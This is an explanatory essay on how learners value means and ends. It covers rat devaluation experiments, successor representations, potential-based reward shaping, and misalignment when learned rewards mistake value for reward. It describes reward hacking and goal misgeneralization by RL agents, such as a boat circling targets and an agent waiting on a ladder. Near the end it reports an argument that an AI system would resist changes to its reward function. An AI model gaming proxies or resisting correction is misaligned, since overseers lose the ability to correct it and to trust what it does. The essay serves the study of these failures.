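Hunger changes what food is worth, but an animal's actions do not always change with it. In 1992 Bernard Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a food they had never eaten, then tested them when they were hungry, with no food available. Hunger did not detectably change how often they pressed unless they had already eaten the food while hungry. This is *incentive learning*, in which an animal has to experience an outcome in its new state before the outcome's new worth affects its actions.

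Dayan's *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* describes a 1995 experiment by Balleine and colleagues that resembles the example of the key and the door. Hungry rats learned to perform one action for a food pellet, then learned that they had to perform another action first. They were tested without pellets, some of them while full. Before the test, some of these full rats had eaten a few pellets away from the apparatus, either while hungry or while full.

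| State during the test | Pellets eaten beforehand | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | None | Usual rate | Usual rate |
| Full | None | Usual rate | Reduced |
| Full | While hungry | Usual rate | Reduced |
| Full | While full | Reduced | Reduced |

TD learning with cached values predicts neither reduction. Being full should not affect the second action until the rat has gone through the chain while full, and eating pellets elsewhere should not affect the first action at all. The first action must have depended on some knowledge of the pellet at the end, combined with an outdated estimate of the pellet's value.

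Dickinson and Balleine proposed that the body's needs act directly on responses close to the food, while actions further back depend on a remembered value that the animal updates by eating. They expected the first action in the sequence to become directly sensitive to hunger after long training, the opposite of what a cached value would imply. Dayan noted that experiments had not settled whether habits behave this way.

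Long training can also make rats resist incentive learning. Their resistance seems to come from eating so many pellets while hungry, rather than from pressing the lever so often. More experience of eating the pellets while full overcomes it.

### A lever that predicted salt

A cue's value can change even if the animal doesn't taste the outcome again. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) played a sound as they put a metal lever into a rat's cage, then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

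The researchers then injected drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the levers without delivering any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it, sniffed it and gnawed it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Some days later, when the rats had enough sodium again, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong salt water since the day of the test.

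A TD learner would have stored a negative value for the salt lever. Its designer could include the body's sodium level in the state, but the learner would still have no experience of what the lever was worth when sodium was low. Dayan had made this objection about an earlier salt experiment.

A simple planner would fail too. It would correctly predict salt but then value it from memory, and the rats had only bad memories of strong salt. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the lever brought back the identity of the taste, and that the brain then computed the taste's value from the body's present needs. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* gives equations for a similar idea, in which the bodily state changes a cue's value at the moment the animal encounters it.

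How dopamine neurons respond to the taste of salt depends on whether the rat needs sodium. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, their activity fell below its resting level when rats with normal sodium tasted a salty solution. In rats short of sodium, it rose sharply, by more than it had for sugar. The reward in the TD error therefore changes with the body's needs, even when the food is the same. Robinson and Berridge also examined the brains of other rats for a protein that marks recent activity. In rats that had both encountered the salt lever and been short of sodium, the protein was more than four times as common in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons.

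The salt lever was only one step from the salt, and nibbling it had no effect. Dayan and Berridge think an animal may still need to taste the outcome before it revalues actions it chooses for their consequences, as in the chain experiment. Robinson and Berridge add that learning to approach the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive.

### Planning and predictive maps

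In the key example, an agent with a model of its environment can revise all its values as soon as it records that the room is empty. It works out that the door now leads to nothing, that the key leads only to the door, and so on back to the start. It can also adapt to a changed lock or a new route. But with four possible actions at each of ten steps, it would already have more than a million sequences to consider. The agent can do some of this work in advance by using replay to update its cached values.

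The *successor representation*, which Dayan introduced in 1993, requires much less calculation. For each state s, the agent stores how often it expects to be in every state s′ from then on, with later visits discounted:

M(s, s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ 1(Sₜ = s′) | S₀ = s]

Here E means the expected value, and 1(Sₜ = s′) is 1 if the agent is in s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. The agent stores the expected reward in each state, R(s′), separately, and multiplies the two:

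V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) R(s′)

In the key example, M(start, door) is 0.9³, or 0.729, and M(key, door) is 0.9. The food gives the door a reward of 1, so the start room is worth 0.729 and the key 0.9, as before. If the agent learns that the door's reward is now 0, all the values become 0 at once. If it learns that food worth 1 is beside the key instead of at the door, the start room's value becomes 0.81 and the corridor's 0.9.

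The agent can learn the map by a TD rule of its own:

M(Sₜ, s′) ← M(Sₜ, s′) + α[1(Sₜ = s′) + γM(Sₜ₊₁, s′) − M(Sₜ, s′)]

These predictions spread back as slowly as value does. M(start, door) first rises above 0 on the fourth run, as the start room's value did. The advantage comes later, when the reward changes but the map stays the same.

An ordinary TD error can then do the rest, as *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* (2025) gives a rule in which the error adjusts a reward weight w(s′) for every state, in proportion to how strongly the present state predicts it:

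w(s′) ← w(s′) + αδₜM(Sₜ, s′)

On the first run after the food disappears, the only error is −1 at the door. This halves the door's weight, which halves all four values, so the start room's value falls from 0.729 to about 0.365. A brain that worked this way could revise the values of distant subgoals quickly and without planning, using the same dopamine signal as in TD(0).

The map is slower to change. Suppose the food is back but someone has changed the lock, and the agent begins its next run at the door, holding the key. It learns that the key no longer leads to the open door, so M(key, door) falls. M(start, door) is stored separately, so it stays at 0.729 until the agent makes more runs from the start. Chen (2021) notes in *On Successor Representations for Value Learning* that the method's best-known use, relearning quickly when rewards change, depends on the world otherwise working as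 before.

The map also depends on how the agent usually moves. If the agent has always walked past a cupboard in the corridor, M(start, cupboard) is close to 0, so even a reward of 10 in the cupboard adds almost nothing to the start room's value.

*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) applies the method to learning like that of Blodgett's rats, which explored their maze before it contained food. A rat could build the map while wandering, and finding food once would then give value to the whole route. How much the rat gained would depend on where it had wandered.

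### Values for more than one goal

Another solution is to store a different value for each goal. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes an agent that gives itself a reward of 1 in its chosen goal state g and 0 elsewhere. Its values and its TD error then depend on g:

δₜ = R_g(Sₜ) + γV_g(Sₜ₊₁) − V_g(Sₜ)

The robots that learned to reach given positions used values of this kind. In the key example, picking up the key is useful when the goal is the food but wasted effort when the goal is a window at the far end of the corridor. An agent that has learned both sets of values can switch goals without relearning, and the key regains its old value when the agent wants food again. The values also describe good routes to each goal, so the agent could head for the cupboard even if it had rarely gone there before. But the agent needs experience relevant to every goal, or a network that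 can generalise from one goal to another, and if the lock changes, its values for everything behind the door will be wrong.

The agent must also decide when to change its goal. Gershman proposes that it should favour goals from which it expects the most positive prediction error. If the agent's current estimates are held fixed, the expected sum of these errors equals the value it would actually get minus its current estimate. If a goal is worth 0.9 and the agent's estimate is 0.3, the sum is 0.6. Once the estimate is correct, the sum is 0 and the agent turns to something else. Gershman cites evidence that people often persist with a poor goal, so someone who keeps fetching the key may have accurate values for a goal they should have dropped.

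*Reward Bases* (2024) takes a related approach to bodily needs. The learner keeps a separate value for each type of reward and weights it by the current need for that reward. Suppose the salt lever has a stored salt value of 1. If the weight on salt is −1 when the rat has plenty of sodium and 1 when it has too little, the lever's value changes from −1 to 1 at once, while the stored value stays the same. The salt experiment therefore rules out a single cached value but not a set of them. Such a set would explain Adams and Dickinson's result only if the rats kept separate values for their two foods.

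### Which method do people use?

Ordinary devaluation cannot distinguish a planner from a learner with a successor representation, because both adjust when a reward changes. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, compared a change in rewards with a change in what leads to what. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the procedure. People first saw two sequences of three pictures, such as A, B, C followed by a large reward and D, E, F followed by a small one. In the next phase, every sequence started with B or E:

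- In one condition the rewards changed places, so that C now brought the small reward and F the large one.
- In the other condition the final pictures changed places, so that B now led to F and E led to C, each with its original reward.

People then chose between A and D, and D was now the better choice in both conditions. A learner with only cached values will still prefer A, because it has not seen A or D since the change. A planner will choose D in both conditions. A learner with a successor representation will choose D when the rewards have changed, but not when the paths have, because its entry for A still predicts C.

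People adjusted better when the rewards changed than when the paths changed. This suggests that they had stored some predictions about distant states, though they may also have used planning. A planner that learned about rewards faster than about paths would show the same difference.

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) tested more kinds of change. In an online game, 520 people looked for either hidden cash in a virtual apartment or their favourite alcoholic drinks in a virtual bar. They learned which of four paths was best, then started from later points on the paths, where something had changed. Finally, they chose again from the beginning. The table shows what the researchers expected. The *reduced* map stores predictions only about places that already had a reward.

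| Change | Cached values | Reduced map | Full map | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An existing reward grows | Fails | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusts |
| A reward appears at a stop on the way to an old one | Fails | Fails | Adjusts | Adjusts |
| A reward appears away from the usual paths | Fails | Fails | Fails | Adjusts |
| The paths lead to different places | Fails | Fails | Fails | Adjusts |

Standard planning, cached values and a mixture of the two all failed to explain people's choices. Musial and colleagues think people probably used a map, perhaps a reduced one, of where they would go if they moved at random. Such a map would include places away from the usual paths. Planning with faster learning about rewards was again a possible explanation. The predictions were also less clear-cut than the table suggests, because in simulations the full map produced its expected pattern only with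 steep discounting of the future.

Half of the participants had high-risk drinking habits, and the researchers expected them to rely more on this kind of map than the others, but they did not. In the bar, both groups seemed to rely less on the map and more on cached values. People can therefore choose more or less flexibly in tasks with the same structure, depending on the setting.

### How much of a subgoal's value is cached

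Some of the best evidence that animals cache the value of an early step comes from second-order conditioning, in which a light gains value by predicting a tone that already predicts food. If the experimenter devalues the food, an animal that plans should lose interest in the light, because the tone now leads to food it doesn't want. According to Dayan, however, second-order conditioning does not depend on the present value of the food. The animal responds as if the light had its own value, as TD learning predicts.

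Dayan's model combines both kinds of value. One comes from a link between the cue and the food itself, and changes as soon as the food loses its worth. The other is an ordinary learned value. The link is stronger when the food follows soon after the cue, so the value of a cue further from the food depends more on the learned part and takes longer to change.

The chain experiment fits this only partly. The action nearest the food changed first, but the earlier action also changed after the rats had eaten a few pellets while full, before they had run through the chain and found the food disappointing. Dayan reproduced this in his model by letting the earlier action use a successor representation, but only during a middle period of training. Before that, the representation had not had enough time to form, and afterwards the action had become a habit.

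Cached value alone therefore cannot explain why a rat performs the first of two actions, at least after moderate training. It may still account for much of the value of cues that have never directly preceded food, and of actions in some well-practised routines. In the human tasks, people chose flexibly across several steps, but they had practised for minutes rather than months. None of these experiments shows how quickly an animal would give up the first step of a long, familiar chain of actions.

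## When a means is rewarded as an end

In the earlier key example, holding the key has a value of 0.9, almost as high as the reward for the food. An agent with correct values still doesn't linger there, because a state's value predicts the return without adding to it. If the agent waits a step with the key in hand, it earns nothing and stays where it was, so waiting has an action value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.9 for opening the door.

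Rewarding the key is different. Suppose a designer gives the agent a reward ρ (rho) for each step it waits with the key. Waiting once before opening the door is now worth ρ + 0.81, which is more than 0.9 if ρ is above 0.09. If waiting once is worthwhile, so is waiting again, and the agent never opens the door. In general, a reward for staying in a state traps the agent there if

ρ > (1 − γ)V(s)

where V(s) is what the state was worth without the extra reward. A patient agent is easier to trap. With γ at 0.99, the key is worth 0.99 and a reward of 0.01 per step is enough, although the reward for the food is a hundred times as large.

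TD learning is working correctly here. If ρ is 0.2 and γ is 0.9, the key's value rises to 2, the corridor's to 1.8 and the start room's to 1.62, so value spreads back from the key just as it did from the food. The agent goes straight to the key and stays there. If the food is then removed, the agent's behaviour doesn't change, whereas an agent that valued the key only as a way to get food would slowly stop valuing the key.

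A reward that the agent can collect only once is less dangerous. The earlier robot that received a reward of 2 for unlocking a door could still gain more reward by going on to its charger.

### Rewards for progress

Designers often reward intermediate steps to speed up learning, a practice called *shaping*. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

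The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) show the same problem in a row of states. The agent loses 1 point for every ordinary step and earns 100 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end. A designer then adds 3 points for each step to the right. The agent can now step right for 2 points and back left for −1, gaining a point every two steps indefinitely. Without discounting, the total eventually exceeds any reward at the goal.

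The designer can fix this by also taking away 3 points for each step to the left. Stepping right and back then costs 2 points, as it did originally. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this result. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) (phi), called its *potential*, and adds this to the reward for every step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

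The added rewards don't change which policies are best, whatever the choice of potentials, as long as the end of the run has a potential of 0. Goal-Space Planning, described earlier, uses estimated values of subgoals as potentials.

The proof starts from Bellman's equation for the best possible action values, Q\*. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F(s, s′) + γ maxₐ′ (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

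This is Bellman's equation for the task with the added rewards, and its solution is Q\* − Φ. Φ is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

If the potentials in the key example are the correct values, waiting with the key now earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09, opening the door earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and finding the food earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. These are the TD errors of an agent that has learned the correct values. Potential-based shaping rewards a rise in value, so an agent gets nothing for staying somewhere valuable.

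Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment, though a designer who knows more about the environment can sometimes use others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) gives a simple explanation of why potentials are safe. It compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping rewards, and the other instead starts with Φ(s) added to all its action values in each state s. If they have the same experiences, they make exactly the same changes to their values, and with the usual methods of choosing actions they are equally likely to take each action. A potential therefore works as a first guess at a state's value, which the agent can correct. Wiewiora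 points out that a bad guess can still slow learning, because if the initial values are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards, which lack the guarantee and can change the best policy. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a boat-racing game in which an agent got rewards for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap. Rewarding the steps of a written answer carries a similar risk if a language model can earn more by adding easy steps.

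### Choices misread as final preferences

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. But a system that learns from human feedback can also mistake means for ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she likes the taste of vegetables or dislikes it and eats them for her health. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

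Marklund and colleagues use a world with three states to show how much damage this confusion can do:

- In the *common state*, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε (epsilon) at each step.
- Leaving takes it to the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on.
- Moving on takes it to the *terminal goal*, where the reward is a large number M. It then returns to the common state.

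The aim is to maximize the average reward per step. Suppose ε is 1/50 and M is 100. A full round takes 52 steps on average, 50 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99. That is about 1.9 per step, the best any policy can do. The worst policy is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose the agent learns from a *proxy*, an imperfect copy of the true rewards, that gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, or 5. Under the proxy, staying there earns 5 per step, while a full round earns 105/52, or about 2 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward falls from a possible 1.9 per step to −1. This happens only because the wait in the common state is long. If leaving that state took 15 steps on average, a round would earn about 6.2 per step under the proxy, and the agent would keep going.

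Marklund and colleagues define the confusion more generally. A proxy *conflates* reward and value if, apart from its scale and a constant, it is a mixture of the two:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*

Here r is the true reward, r̂ is the proxy, and β (beta) is the share of value in the mixture. V\* is the value of each state under the best policy. Because this world has no discounting, V\* measures only how far future rewards exceed the best average. The table gives the figures for the same example, with the value of the common state set to 0.

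| State | True reward | Value | Proxy with 3% value | Proxy with 4% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 95.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 98.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

A full round earns just under 2 per step by either proxy. At 3%, the agent still does slightly better by going round, but at 4% it does better by staying at the instrumental goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a tiny share of value makes staying better if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The loss also has no upper limit. With M at 1,000 and the same ε, the best policy would earn about 19 per step, while the trapped agent would still earn −1.

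A common method of learning rewards from people can produce this mixture. The system shows someone two short recordings of behaviour and asks which is better. It assumes that the answer depends only on the rewards within each recording:

P(first preferred) = σ(rewards in first − rewards in second)

The function σ turns the difference into a probability, which is 50% when the totals are equal. But people also care about where a recording ends. Someone who sees one robot pick up a key and another walk past it may prefer the first because a key opens doors. Marklund and colleagues model people as adding the value of the final state to the rewards along the way. If each recording shows only one step, and both start in the same state, the person's choice depends only on the values of the two final states. The system treats this difference in value as a difference in reward. Given enough comparisons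 linking all the states, the reward it learns is V\* plus a constant.

In the example, the method would give the instrumental goal a reward of 95.2, and the agent would never leave. According to the proofs in the extended version by Marklund and colleagues, with ε at 1/50 this happens whenever M is above about 1.02. The trip is only worth making if M exceeds 1, so the method fails in almost every case where the agent should make it. With longer recordings, the system learns a mixture of reward and value.

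Learning each action's advantage over the state's value would be safer. The best action then earns 0 and every other action earns less, so waiting with the key would earn −0.09. In 2024, Bradley Knox and colleagues noted that using the exact advantages as rewards preserves the best policies, but when they used learned approximations, agents did poorly in several test environments.

A task is vulnerable when the agent can't often return to the states with high rewards but can often visit states that have high value and bring less than the average reward. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to get past a ladder to reach a key and finish the level, which ends the game. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play it with rewards learned from people. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and the agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely.

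Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist may first ask a patient to resist an urge for a minute, then for longer. A system rewarded for the first step could repeat it forever, because a cured patient would stop coming. The researchers expect the problem to arise in many complex environments, but have proved it only for the three-state world. They think that rewards learned in practice are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

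### More keys than chests

An agent can overvalue a means even if nobody rewards the means itself. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and locked chests, and rewarded it only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key let the agent open another chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of a run trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

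Langosco's team describes the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests. But it may not have treated keys as an end. In training, picking up another key nearly always led to another reward, so a high value for doing so was correct, and nothing taught the network that this value should depend on how many chests were left. Further training in the test mazes could help separate the two explanations. If the keys had only inherited value, the agent should gradually stop collecting the useless ones, whereas an agent rewarded for keys themselves would continue.

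Later work supports the idea that the training tasks were too uniform. This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. A simpler case is CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs through a level to collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end learned to run to the end, and usually ignored the coin when it was in the middle of the level. An agent trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained by a different method, ACE, learned to pursue the coin even though its training levels only had coins at the end. ACE continued to learn in the new levels but received no information about reward there.

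*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to keys and chests. In most mazes with three keys and ten chests, an agent that wants keys for their own sake behaves much like one that wants only chests. In mazes with ten keys and three chests, it makes long detours. An ordinary average over training mazes gives mazes of the second kind little weight if they are rare. The aim of *minimax regret* is instead to minimise the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible score, so a rare maze can matter a lot if the agent does badly in it.

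### Motives that outlive their origins

People also pursue things that were once only means. The American psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that adult motives can become independent of the needs they first served, and he called this *functional autonomy*. A former sailor may long for the sea, though he first went there to earn a living. A good worker may feel driven to do a job carefully even when income and praise no longer depend on it. Allport thought such motives sustain themselves, and that their history doesn't explain why they continue.

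TD learning can explain the sailor without this assumption, because a sailor who never goes back to sea has no experience that would lower the sea's cached value. The worker is harder to explain, because years of careful work without any benefit should have brought many negative prediction errors. Perhaps the work has acquired rewards of its own, such as the pleasure of using a skill, or has become a habit. We can't tell from Allport's examples whether one of these happened or the means truly became an end.

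Some ends may have started as means in evolution. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, who found that evolved reward functions often reward means as well as ends because this speeds up learning. Biologists explain inborn desires for food and play in much the same way. Food and play contribute only indirectly to an animal's reproduction, but an animal that felt no reward until it had offspring would have very little to learn from.

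Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argues in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that a good enough planner would not need such rewards. It could eat because it foresaw the consequences of starving, just as people open car doors without valuing open car doors for their own sake. Someone who wants chocolate from a supermarket picks up the car keys, but puts them back if the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there.

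To make the distinction exact, Yudkowsky describes an ideal decision-maker that assigns utility only to outcomes. An action has *expected utility*, the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose your sister has pneumonia, and you assign utility 1 to her survival and 0 to her death. If she has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, giving her penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Penicillin has no utility of its own, so if you learned that it would kill her, you would no longer want to give it to her.

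Utility and expected utility are both numbers, but Yudkowsky treats them as different types, like wind speed and temperature. Marklund and colleagues' reward-learning system makes the error of using one in place of the other when it treats value as reward. Yudkowsky sees instrumental value as a shortcut that saves the planner from working out every consequence, and that the planner should drop when it stops being accurate. For example, getting into the car is usually a good step towards the supermarket, but not if the only way in is to rip off the door with a steam shovel.

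He fears the human brain does not keep the two types apart. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same kind of belief, though the first may depend entirely on the second. He thinks people probably don't store the full history of how their values arose, so they must work out which are final by imagining cases where a means no longer leads to its usual end. He offers this as an observation about moral argument and cites no experiments. But the devaluation experiments suggest that rats' brains, at least, keep some link between an action and its purpose.

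Byrnes thinks people judge a plan by the values their brains have already learned, even when they know that these don't match the reward the plan would bring. He has never taken cocaine, and knows that it would give him very intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. Reading about the drug doesn't change this, though taking it would. By the same reasoning, a person could know that an old ambition will no longer bring any satisfaction and still feel drawn to it.

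What a person comes to value therefore depends on how the brain assigns credit. Byrnes's basic rule is that whatever thought is active when the reward arrives gets the credit, so someone who wins a prize might credit hard work or lucky underwear. He adds that the rule has limits. Rats easily learn to feel sick at a taste that came before vomiting and to freeze at a sound that came before a shock, but they don't easily learn to feel sick at a sound or freeze at a taste. Credit for sickness can reach a taste from several hours earlier, far longer than the ten-second trace measured in people's choices. And the first thought that predicts a reward well tends to keep the credit, as in blocking.

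One reader pointed out that an AI system built this way would use its current values to judge a plan to change its reward function, and would usually reject the plan. Byrnes agreed that a system with preferences about the future would try to control any such change. If the system had already come to value a means highly, it might protect that value along with its others.

Byrnes used to make a stronger claim, that brain algorithms contain no deep distinction between instrumental and final preferences. He wrote that if a thought seems good, the computation looks the same whichever kind of preference makes it seem good. In January 2026 he deleted the section on how the two kinds are mixed together, saying that everything in it was "wrong, or confused, or redundant" with the rest of the essay. He did not say which parts were wrong, so the deletion doesn't show that he now thinks the brain makes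 a deep distinction between them.

He still proposes a way to recover some of the lost history in an AI system. Its designers could give it a separate value function for each basic drive, such as curiosity or a wish to help. Suppose a way of thinking is useful for brainstorming, which is useful for proving theorems, which is useful for fixing programs, and so on for ten more links. Even if nobody understood that way of thinking, the designers could use the separate values to see how much of its appeal comes from each drive, though not whether all the links still hold.
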